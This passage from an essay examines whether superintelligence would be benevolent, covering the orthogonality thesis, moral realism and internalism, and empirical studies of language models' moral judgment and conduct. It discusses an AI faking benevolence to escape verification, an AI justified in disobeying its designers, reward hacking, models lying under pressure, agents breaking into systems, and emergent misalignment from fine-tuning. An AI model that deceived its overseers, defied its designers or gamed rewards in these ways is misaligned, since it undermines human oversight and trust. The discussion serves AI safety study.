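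Armstrong also quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The joke works because "all rational beings would share a morality" sounds plausible, even though on Armstrong's definition of intelligence it is close to the absurd-sounding claim that "all very efficient algorithms would do the same task."

The defence is weak because Armstrong argues mainly against the view that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, even if its designers tried to prevent this. That view is the "necessarily" version of the hopeful argument, and the "probably" version doesn't need it. Builders could make houses without doors, but nearly all houses have doors because people who pay for houses want to get in. Superintelligences with terrible goals might likewise be possible but rare, since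 hardly any developers want a machine that kills them.

Armstrong admits that the arguments do not prove the thesis for agents people could build, though they make it more likely. Armstrong also draws a modest practical lesson, that designers must work on an agent's goals directly because high intelligence does not guarantee good ones. This follows from the argument, but the closing remark that there are "no shortcuts" to knowing what an agent wants goes further than the argument supports. If intelligent systems turned out to be benevolent more often than not, a system's intelligence would be some evidence about its goals, though not enough to justify risking the world.

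### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways greater intelligence might lead to kinder behaviour. An intelligent agent might cooperate because it benefits from doing so, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman conclude that none of these is likely to be enough to make a highly intelligent AI benevolent unless people deliberately design it to be.

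People have many selfish reasons to cooperate. They expect favours in return, want a good reputation, and live in societies that punish bad behaviour. According to LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki entry Fox helped to write, these reasons apply to an AI only while humans have roughly as much power as it does. A much more capable AI would not care about any reward or punishment humans could deliver. In a 2010 talk, Fox compared this with the way people treat animals, particularly horses. A farmer who ploughs with a horse has a reason to feed it well, but loses that reason after buying a tractor.

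In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon agrees with Fox that people should engineer benevolence carefully rather than wait for it to appear. But he thinks the horse example is too narrow, and points to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. That movement shows the strong becoming kinder to the weak without needing anything from them. It is poor evidence that cooperation is advantageous, though, because campaigners for animals mostly act out of sympathy, which humans already have and a machine might not.

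An agent with a lasting benevolent disposition stays kind even when kindness no longer benefits it, unlike one that cooperates only for gain. An agent may have selfish reasons to acquire such a disposition, because others trust a person who cannot bring themselves to cheat more than one who is merely calculating. The machine in the story about Alice would rewrite its goals for the same reason. However, the change makes sense only if other agents have something to offer and can check that the change is real. A machine that expected to overtake humanity soon might do better by faking benevolence. Miller and colleagues tell a story in which a paperclip machine has come to care about people, then worries that its past self hid a mechanism in its code to switch it back later, and uses a great deal of computing power to look for it. Humans trying to verify the machine's kindness would face the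 same problem and be much less able to solve it.

Finally, some people start out being good to gain some advantage and come to value goodness in itself. The LessWrong entry attributes this observation to Immanuel Kant, but says the same shift is unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI because the AI would try to preserve its goals. Coming to care about people for their own sake would usually be a loss by the standard of its current goals.

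Fox's talk added a reason to expect that goals not aimed at human welfare would harm it. Humans can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so an AI that rearranged matter on a large scale for some unrelated purpose would probably make human life impossible. The argument is good for predicting what happens once a powerful machine has such a purpose, but it is little help in judging how likely the machine is to have one, since designers do not pick goals by drawing arrangements of atoms at random.

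Cannon also questions whether a machine could pursue a simple goal so hard that it made the goal impossible to achieve. A superintelligence that wanted to make money, for example, would be foolish to wipe out everyone who uses money. That seems right, but it gives a machine reason to spare people only as far as its goal depends on them, and a machine could make paperclips without them.

### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

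A different objection accepts that a certain kind of intelligence is compatible with any goal, but denies that this kind is the dangerous one. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote about Fox's talk) develop it in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reduce the standard argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence to two premises. The first is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

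They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine needs more of the general intelligence that people have. The claim about goals is true of instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find means to a given end without reconsidering that end. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

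They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess program that considers only the board is like the soldier and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the board and realise that it needs electricity, that people might switch it off, and that killing its opponents would stop them from winning. But a machine that can think that broadly could surely also ask whether winning at chess is worth it.

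Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program. On the usual account, the program can think that it should kill all humans to improve its chances of winning, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. But it supposedly cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and so should be avoided. Müller and Cannon write that the line between what it can and cannot think "seems to be arbitrary".

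Häggström replies that there is no such line, because a superintelligent Go program could think about all of these propositions, though it might not accept them. It could also consider the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to reject that. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad if the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "forbidden by the Ten Commandments", the program could agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because it does not care about the Ten Commandments.

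On this view, the program's great intelligence is entirely instrumental. It includes the ability to reflect on final goals, and Häggström thinks a superintelligence would probably do so at least sometimes. But it would judge its goal by the standard it already has, and usually conclude that it should keep it. Müller and Cannon object that humans reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. Häggström thinks this may show confusion more than superior intelligence, since people often don't know what they ultimately want. For him, the nearest human equivalent of the machine's clarity about what it wants is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy his next dose.

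Häggström's reply answers the charge that "intelligence" changes meaning, because a machine could use one kind of intelligence both to escape control and to serve a fixed goal. The reply does not show that real machines would have fixed goals, and Häggström accepts that it would fail if moral truth could motivate any mind intelligent enough to grasp it. Müller and Cannon also allow that they may have made a mistake, and they think the stakes are high enough to keep investigating the risk.

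### Could learning bring values with it?

Even if high intelligence is compatible in principle with bad goals, the process that produces intelligence might also tend to produce good values. In a 2020 argument that Dung discusses, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations depend on each other. He cited the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as part of the support. If he is right, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve other problems.

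Dung points out that Railton's argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since Railton does not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. If correct, his argument would still make one unlikely. Dung mainly replies that understanding morality does not entail being motivated by it. A superintelligence might answer moral questions better than any human and have no desire to act on its answers.

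The reply works if a machine only has to learn to judge correctly, but less well if some abilities can be learned only by a mind that already cares about certain things. A child, for example, may learn to read other people's feelings partly because those feelings matter to the child. Dung accepts that discovering such abilities would undermine the thesis. As evidence against them, Dung cites reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some results and not others. This method can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether such a variety of rewards could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

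Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Railton and argues that real intelligence cannot be separated from values. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together. A bitter taste, for example, is both unpleasant and a prediction that a berry may be poisonous. Values direct attention to the few things that matter, and without them a mind would have far too much to consider. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. The real world does not limit moves or turns in this way, so Heylighen thinks a machine that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would never finish deciding what to do.

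According to Heylighen, language models avoid this problem by learning from human writing what people find relevant and absorbing human values in the process. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

An intelligent agent must ignore most of what it could think about, but what it attends to need not be what a good person would care about. A burglar walking down a street notices open windows and the absence of dogs because they help him choose a house to rob. Chess programs also choose good moves without examining every sequence, and they aim only to win. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts work in one narrow field, and that a general mind needs many values that check one another. Those values could still be bad. Human writing contains plenty of cruelty and ambition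 as well as kindness, and Heylighen agrees that developers still have to train models to refuse harmful requests.

### How likely are bad goals?

These objections do not rule out a superintelligence with bad goals. They are relevant to how likely one is, as are the goals developers aim for and how often they fail to instill them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis in a suitably modest form: training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the moral good.

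Häggström describes a possibility, which Armstrong suggested, that there might be a moderate number of goals that a superintelligence could settle on as it revises its goal over time, some much better for people than others. This lies between the orthogonality thesis, which suggests that it could settle on almost any goal, and the view that it could settle only on the one true morality. In this intermediate case, designers would have less freedom than Bostrom's graph implies, and would need to start the machine with a goal close enough to a good one for its later thinking to lead it there.

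## Whether knowledge of moral truth would make a superintelligence good

If every highly intelligent mind ended up following the one true morality, its starting goal would hardly matter. A machine that began by wanting only paperclips would work out that they are not worth a human life, and would stop. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined this possibility as one of four challenges to the usual account of what a superintelligence would want. That account, named after Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, combines the orthogonality thesis with convergent instrumental goals.

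### The argument in three premises

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which ones are true.
3. An agent that knows it ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, strongly enough that it acts.

If all three premises are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent does what it morally ought to do. Häggström showed that the argument needs all three, not just the first, moral realism. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

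The machine that wants a deeper harbour might still drown the fishing village to get one. If there are no moral truths, it might sincerely believe that deep harbours are the highest good, and there would be no moral truth to lead it to another view. If there are moral truths but no amount of thinking reveals them, the machine could know that they exist without being able to find out what they are. If it knows that drowning people is wrong but this knowledge does not move it, it will drown them anyway. The knowledge must also move it "strongly enough", because a slight reluctance would not stop it.

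Häggström remarks that all this would require a very benign universe, with definite facts about good and bad and laws guaranteeing that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter worked for the good. He doubts that we live in such a universe but cannot rule it out, so he thinks the argument should lower our estimate of the risk from superintelligence, though not to zero.

A more modest version of the argument concludes that a superintelligence is likely, rather than certain, to be moral. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online post, argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if moral truths are part of reality, they will tend to have true moral beliefs too. Believing that an act is wrong then gives them a good reason and motive not to do it. One reader replied that "likely" does not follow, because the strength of these tendencies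 is unknown. Simple arithmetic supports this objection. If intelligence correlated at 0.3 with true moral beliefs, and true moral beliefs correlated at 0.3 with good goals, the correlation between intelligence and good goals through that chain would be only 0.09.

### Socrates and Swinburne

The idea that knowledge makes people good is at least as old as Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, in which Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong. He thinks a man who drinks too much tonight, apparently knowing that he will feel ill tomorrow, has misjudged the size of the pleasure. It looks bigger because it is close, as a nearby tree looks bigger than a distant one. Aristotle objected that people plainly do act against their better judgment, but added that they may know better only in the way that a drunk knows the verses he is reciting.

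Even if Socrates was right about people, his argument relies on a desire they already have. He assumes that everyone wants their own life to go well, and he believes that wrongdoing makes it go badly, so people who learn what is right learn how to get what they want. A paperclip machine does not want a good life, so learning what one consists of would give it no reason to change.

The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne applies a similar idea to God. Bowen (2012), in *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, quotes his claim that any omniscient and perfectly free being must, as a matter of logic, be perfectly good. To judge that an act is good is to see a reason for doing it. Someone who sees which act they have most reason to do, but does something else, must be giving in to an influence other than reason, such as a craving or a bad temper. An omniscient being makes no mistakes about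 what is good, and a perfectly free being is under no such influence, so a being with both qualities always does what it has most reason to do. *The Perfect Goodness of God* (2013) explains that Swinburne uses this argument to show that the idea of a perfectly good person is coherent if the idea of a perfectly free and omniscient person is.

The argument depends on moral realism. Swinburne holds in *God and Morality* that there would be moral truths even if God did not exist, although God's existence affects what they are. The argument also does not imply that a perfect being always has one best option. According to *Response to Papers Critiquing “God’s Moral Goodness”* (Swinburne 2023), God does the best act when there is one, one of the best when several are equally good, and otherwise a good act.

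The philosopher T. J. Mawson discusses an objection from Wes Morriston, who asks whether a supposedly omnipotent and necessarily good being could maliciously torture an innocent child. Morriston argues that if there is no possible situation in which it does so, it is not omnipotent, and if there is one, it is not necessarily good. The objection matters more for theology than for AI, since a superintelligence does not have to be omnipotent.

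In Swinburne's argument, God's goodness depends on freedom from every influence except reason, as well as on knowledge. A machine with a built-in desire for paperclips would lack that freedom, like a person with a craving that never fades. Greater intelligence would give it more knowledge but would not weaken the desire. To use Swinburne's argument, designers would have to build a mind with no desires of its own and hope that its judgments about what is good would move it to act. If Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone without a desire, such a mind would do nothing.

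### Could a superintelligence discover moral truth?

People have disagreed about morality for thousands of years, which might suggest that there are no moral truths or no way to discover them. Swinburne replies that some people can see the truth despite this disagreement, and that "reflective equilibrium" can settle many disputes. This means adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. A superintelligence could do this with far more cases than any philosopher, and would notice every inconsistency.

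A consistent set of moral beliefs can still be false. Suppose one thinker starts out believing that only pleasure matters, and another that promises matter for their own sake. Each could remove every contradiction and end up with a complete moral system, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake in reasoning. A superintelligence would need more than consistency to tell which system was true.

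Evolution makes the problem harder. Parents who believed they had special duties to their own children probably left more descendants than those who did not, whether or not such duties exist. If natural selection explains our moral beliefs in this way, we might have held the same beliefs even if they were false. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments make it harder both to state the problem of giving AI good values and to solve it. For example, a machine that learned its morality from people might inherit their errors.

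Realists can answer that evolution did not prepare people for calculus either, yet people discovered it through general reasoning. This is a good answer if morality is enough like mathematics. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs and usually agree on the result, and moral philosophers have no method that works nearly as well.

Another test is whether more intelligent people have better moral views. Dung describes an argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Most of the top researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler, with exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg. But many of those who left, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish and had been driven out by the regime. A fairer test would compare scientists whom the Nazis did not threaten with equally safe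 people in other occupations. One reader of the online post used an AI model that predicts how answers to survey questions correlate. It predicted no meaningful positive link between scores on the ACT, an American college admission test, and statements about doing good. This evidence is weak too, because it relies on what people say about themselves.

### How many philosophers accept the premises?

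The 2020 PhilPapers survey is the largest survey of professional philosophers. According to Dung, 65.35% of the participating metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accept or lean towards moral realism. In the same group, 41.18% favour moral internalism and 44.80% favour externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at all motivated to do it.

Philosophers as a whole are just as divided. PhilPeople's *Moral motivation* reports that 41.01% of the 1,429 respondents to this question favoured internalism and 39.33% externalism. In departments like those in the first survey, in 2009, support for internalism has since fallen from 34.91% to 29.63%, while support for externalism has risen from 29.75% to 33.18%.

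Going only by the two figures for metaethicists, the share who accept both realism and internalism could be anywhere from about 7% to about 41%. Multiplying the figures gives about 27%, which would be correct only if a person's view on one question had no connection with their view on the other.

Moral realists are somewhat more likely to be externalists, so fewer philosophers accept both realism and internalism than would if the views were unrelated. For the 2009 survey, PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* gives a correlation of 0.194 between moral realism and externalism. This makes sense, because someone who thinks moral facts are as independent of us as facts about rocks can easily imagine a person who knows them and does not care. The correlation is for philosophers in general, but if it held equally among metaethicists in 2020, about 22% of them would accept both realism and internalism.

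Even this figure is not the probability that the argument is sound, because experts can be wrong and the survey had no question on whether moral truths are knowable, although Dung notes that few philosophers now defend scepticism about moral knowledge. The survey's "internalism" option also covered several views, most of them too weak to support the argument.

### The man who does not mind Tuesdays

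Another argument for the same conclusion starts with pain. Parfit imagined a man who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man has made no factual mistake. He knows how bad the agony will be, that he is the one who will suffer it, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit considered his preference irrational because the day a pain falls on is no reason to prefer it.

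Some opponents of the orthogonality thesis build on this example. They argue that if the man is irrational, people's goals can be irrational, as well as their ways of pursuing them. A superintelligence would reason better than people about everything, so it would notice such faults in its own goals. Wanting paperclips for their own sake seems at least as pointless as ignoring pain on Tuesdays. The machine would therefore give up paperclips and pursue something worthwhile, such as happiness.

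But the man seems irrational partly because his preferences clash over time. On Monday he would pay £10 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, even though it would hurt far more on Tuesday. When the surgeon starts on Tuesday, the man would pay another £10 to stop and wait until Wednesday. He would then be £20 poorer, with the same appointment as before. A good planner would foresee this and avoid it. A paperclip machine doesn't have this problem, because its goal is the same every day.

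A fairer comparison would be a man whose preferences never clash, because he does not mind pain on Tuesdays before, during or after it. He never pays to reverse his own decisions, so it is much less clear that he is irrational. He may just be very unusual, and we might wonder whether a sensation he does not mind at all is really pain.

Parfit could still be right that some consistent preferences are irrational. But "rational" then means responding properly to what is worth wanting, whereas "intelligent" in Bostrom's sense means good at prediction and planning. Parfit's original man shows how different these can be. He already has all the relevant facts, so it is not clear what he would learn by becoming more intelligent. Anyone who insists that a sufficiently clever man would start to care about Tuesdays is assuming what the example was meant to prove.

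The argument works better for a mind that can suffer. People in agony know from feeling it that it is bad, and a machine with feelings might learn this in the same way. A machine without feelings could not. But a machine that learned this from its own pain would still have to come to care about everyone else's. High intelligence does not guarantee that step, at least in humans, since intelligent psychopaths care about their own pain and not about other people's.

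### Dung's reply: the amoral expert

In reply to the three-premise argument, Dung grants strong internalism, the view that moral judgment and motivation are linked without exception. Dung argues that an amoral superintelligence would still be possible.

In reply, externalists cite amoralists as evidence against internalism. Amoralists understand morality very well in theory but are completely unmoved by it. One might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives friends good advice, yet has no inclination to act on any of it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually agree that such people exist but deny that they make sincere moral judgments. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that people can use "ought" in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what others call obligatory". Other internalists think that amoralists do not fully grasp what moral words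 mean.

Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment, not a prediction that thinking about morality will cause anyone to behave well. Bachelors are unmarried by definition, but this does not prevent a bachelor from marrying. It only means that we stop calling him a bachelor once he does. Strong internalism likewise allows that a superintelligence could say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgment, which, as Dung observes, "is not comforting".

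An opponent could answer that a machine incapable of sincere moral judgment lacks moral knowledge, and so is not a superintelligence. But the machine fails to make such judgments only because its moral statements do not motivate it, and Dung argues that this has nothing to do with how intelligent it is. Bostrom's definition also requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, so a machine could fall short in this one and still qualify. A stricter definition would exclude the machine without changing how dangerous it is.

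The reply does not rule out a psychological version of the third premise. Perhaps any mind that fully understood what suffering is like would come to care about it, however we define "judgment". This is an empirical claim about how minds work, so its defenders would need evidence that it holds for minds built very differently from ours.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, conditional internalism, on which moral judgments motivate only people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might easily not be psychologically normal. Practical rationality looks more promising, since we would expect a superintelligence to be rational. But if "practically rational" means good at achieving one's goals, the paperclip machine meets the condition and is a counterexample to the view. If it includes responding to moral reasons, we cannot assume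 that an intelligent machine is practically rational.

Many internalists also accept that other motives can outweigh moral ones. A machine whose reluctance to kill a person was as strong as its desire for a thousand paperclips would have some moral motivation, but it would still kill whenever more than a thousand paperclips were at stake. The online post concedes in a note that even a perfectly rational and intelligent agent might not be moral.

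### A moral agent that disobeys its designers

*Against Coercion* predicts that an AI that was already a moral agent would follow any objective moral values, whatever its designers wanted. The prediction rests on a claim about duty. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya argues that a moral agent must pursue the good regardless of its orders, so it would be morally obliged to disobey if its designers gave it values that conflicted with the true ones. She expects at least one such conflict, because designers treat AI systems as mere tools, and a system that understood itself as a moral agent would reject that.

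On this argument, an AI that refused an order might be right to do so, which reverses the usual worry about disobedient machines. But Sekatskaya also stresses that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it. People can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and a free agent must be able to do wrong. The argument therefore explains why an AI should follow objective values but does not support the prediction that it will.

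Sekatskaya's definition of agency makes the prediction even less secure. It requires only "weak reasons-responsiveness", which means that in at least one possible situation the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. A man who cheats on his taxes but would pay in full if he expected an audit meets that standard. The definition also requires a stable character with preferences and higher-order goals, but it doesn't require these to be good. An agent with such a character is influenced by more than reason, unlike Swinburne's God, which never does wrong because only reason influences it.

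Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a more demanding standard for saying that an AI has its own ethics. The AI must work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu compares Deep Blue, whose success at chess observers attributed to massive calculation and human-written rules, with AlphaGo, which found new Go strategies that professional players then studied and copied. Lu suggests that people would have similar grounds for crediting an AI with its own ethics if it developed moral principles that its designers had not supplied and that humans could learn from.

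Lu's definition of a machine with its own ethics requires the machine to intend to do right. A machine that understood morality perfectly but did not care about it would not qualify, just as Dung's paperclip machine does not count as making moral judgments. The definition does not require the machine's principles to be true, so a machine could qualify by reasoning its way to a morality that no human would accept and following it conscientiously, even if that morality were wrong.

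### If the truth is unwelcome

A superintelligence that knew and followed the moral truth could still be very bad for people. Häggström discusses an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Suppose that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram and per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would take them apart too. Everyone would die even though the superintelligence was morally good, as the argument predicted.

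If hedonistic utilitarianism were true but did not motivate machines, designers could choose a machine's values, and would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine converts almost everything into hedonium but leaves the Milky Way to humans, other animals and their descendants. Since there are about a hundred billion other galaxies, this would sacrifice only around one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure. A machine strictly committed to maximizing pleasure would reject even that sacrifice.

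Dung thinks that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may well be true, but people would first have to know that it was good, and a superintelligence's assurance would not be enough. Its behaviour might not settle the question either. Swinburne argues that the same general moral principles apply to God and to humans, but that what they require depends on an agent's power and knowledge. For example, a surgeon may cut a patient open when a passer-by may not. If the same is true of a superintelligence, some of its acts could be right even though they look monstrous.

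A rough calculation shows how little a superintelligence's word would prove. Suppose people think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that morality requires humanity to make way for something better, and a 1 in 20 chance that their machine has bad goals and would tell them this whether or not it was true. A good machine would say it only if it was true. If the machine does say it, they should still think it only about 2% likely to be true, and should be about 98% confident that the machine has bad goals.

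This reasoning depends on people's existing moral views being roughly right. A reader of the online post suggested that if those views are badly wrong, the truth could look almost arbitrary to us. A slave owner in 1750 who felt sure that owning people was acceptable could have used the same calculation to dismiss a machine that told him to free them.

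## What current AI systems show about capability and morality

Nobody can yet test these arguments on a machine far more capable than people, but researchers can compare existing language models. These are AI systems, like those behind ChatGPT, that learn from enormous amounts of text. Some are far more capable than others, and if intelligence tends to make a mind good, we would expect the more capable models to be morally better.

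"Morally better" can mean several things, and studies of language models variously measure agreement with human moral judgments, the stability of a model's judgments under pressure, and conduct. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Similarly, a tax inspector may agree with nearly everyone that taking bribes is wrong but drop this view when a senior colleague disagrees, or hold it firmly and take bribes anyway.

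### Agreement with human judgments

Larger language models agree more closely with people about whom a self-driving car should save. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations, including some models both with and without extended reasoning, on dilemmas modeled on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about unavoidable crashes. The models had between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Parameter count is a rough guide to capability.

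The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the ages of the people at risk, how many there were, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Takemoto calculated how strongly each factor affected a model's choices, which gave nine numbers per model, and compared these with the same nine numbers for the human participants. The distance D between the two sets shrinks as the number of parameters S grows:

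D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in parameters cuts the distance between models and people by about 21% (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). At that rate, halving the distance takes about a thousand times more parameters. Size accounts for only half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50). Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, and the reasoning helped small models most.

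A model can agree with the average participant and still be wrong. In the original experiment, people tended to save those of high social status over those of low status, and a model that copied this preference would get a better score. Even a perfect score would not show that a model cared about people, since it might only know what they prefer.

As models grow, their choices about car crashes can approach the human average while their broader values resemble those of no human population. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with about 95,000 responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries what matters to them. The advanced models clustered tightly around an idealised set of values, outside the range of the human groups. Most models were further from the most similar country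 than any two countries were from each other.

Researchers have also assessed moral reasoning, with mixed results. In one test, human experts wrote scoring guides for 1,000 moral cases, and leading models' analyses scored poorly against them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reuses these cases but has the models write scoring guides, as the experts did. The models' guides matched the experts' better than their open-ended answers had, and many of the remaining differences could simply reflect how many considerations a moral problem involves. This suggests that the models could identify more of what matters in these cases than their first answers showed.

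### Stability under pressure

A good adviser should change its mind only for good reasons. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They asked every question plainly, and then again with a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most other people favoured one of the answers. They counted how often a misleading note made a model abandon the answer they treated as correct.

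More capable models were much harder to mislead on factual questions. Kim and Flanigan measured capability as a model's accuracy on the factual questions without any note. The correlation between capability and susceptibility was ρ = −0.78 (p = .013), where −1 would mean that susceptibility always fell as capability rose. Moral questions showed no trend (ρ = +0.03, p = .932). With the strongest notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most capable model in the study, gave up 6.4% of its correct factual answers and 13.1% of its correct moral ones.

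Asking the models to reason briefly before answering made them easier to mislead, raising the average share of moral answers they abandoned from 37.1% to 50.7%. Kim and Flanigan used another model to classify 500 pieces of reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer. In 35% of the factual cases, the model reached the right conclusion in its reasoning but gave the other answer. In 82% of the moral cases, the misleading note had affected the reasoning itself. For example, a model might argue that staying late to help the boss is common and therefore morally fine. An instruction not to conform to outside opinion cut the share of abandoned moral answers to 16.3%, but it made the models equally resistant to notes that pointed to the benchmark's answer.

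A serious weakness of these results is that the correct moral answers the models gave up may have been guesses. Without any note, the nine models matched the benchmark on an average of only 50.3% of the moral questions, about what guessing would give, and none scored above 53.4%. They followed helpful and misleading notes on moral questions at almost the same rate (36.8% and 37.1%). Kim and Flanigan call this a distinct failure of moral judgment, but guessing would produce the same pattern, because a note would change right guesses as often as wrong ones.

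Nine models are also too few to rule out a trend. The correlation recalculated from the study's table for the strongest notes is about −0.13 with all nine models, slightly different from the published figure. It is about −0.45 without the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which gave up only 11.5% of its moral answers. The models are also well behind today's best. The study shows that GPT-4o's greater factual knowledge did not make its moral judgments on these questions reliable, but it does not establish whether moral stability improves with capability.

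### Explanations and choices

A model may be better at explaining moral choices than at making them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other AI models then graded the answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. They placed 86% of the answers at Stages 5 and 6, which account for only about 20% of people. About half of human adults are at Stage 4, reasoning mainly from rules and social order.

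For most models, explanations and choices broadly matched. In some, the explanations appealed to lofty principles but the choices better fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling". It was worst in some mid-sized models and mildest in the largest models trained for reasoning. The most capable models therefore did comparatively well on this measure, though their training for reasoning may explain this better than their size.

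Kohlberg's stages are a questionable way to measure the mismatch, because he graded people's reasons rather than their decisions. A man's refusal to steal the drug could reflect Stage 1 reasoning, if he fears prison, or much more advanced reasoning, if he thinks that everyone must respect property. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure may be circular, because developers train models to talk about rights and dignity, and that kind of talk scores highest on Kohlberg's scale.

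The concern does not depend on Kohlberg. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. A test that grades only the final answer cannot detect this.

Humans, like AI models, don't always choose in line with their stated values. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked ten leading models and 55 people about their values, then had them choose responses to advice requests based on Reddit posts. Their stated values correlated only weakly with the values reflected in their choices, at about 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people.

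### Conduct

Honesty is one of the easier kinds of conduct to test, because researchers can compare what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's own belief, even if the belief is wrong. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tests models for use by the Dutch government, reports a weak tendency for more accurate models to be more honest, although GPT-5 was the most accurate model tested and the least honest.

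The gap between judgment and conduct may grow when models act as agents, carrying out tasks with some independence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, reports that models that score well on tests of moral judgment can act destructively when their goals conflict or when they face social pressure. In August 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that capable OpenAI agents had broken into another organisation's systems the previous month (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

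A model does not need a bad goal to behave badly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, a consistent pull towards the wrong answer, and variance, which is inconsistency:

error = bias² + variance

A model with a large bias behaves as if it were pursuing the wrong objective, while one with a large variance fails unpredictably. A model with good values might therefore still do harm through inconsistency. More capable models make fewer errors overall, but the share caused by inconsistency grows or shrinks depending on how difficult the task is.

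### Emergent misalignment

Developers often adapt a finished model to a new job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security flaws. None of the examples was about violence or human extinction, but when people asked the fine-tuned model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes recommended violence as a way to make money quickly or argued for getting rid of humanity. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly across many others.

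The effect was real, but its size varied with the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study got misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, but its researchers had selected those questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

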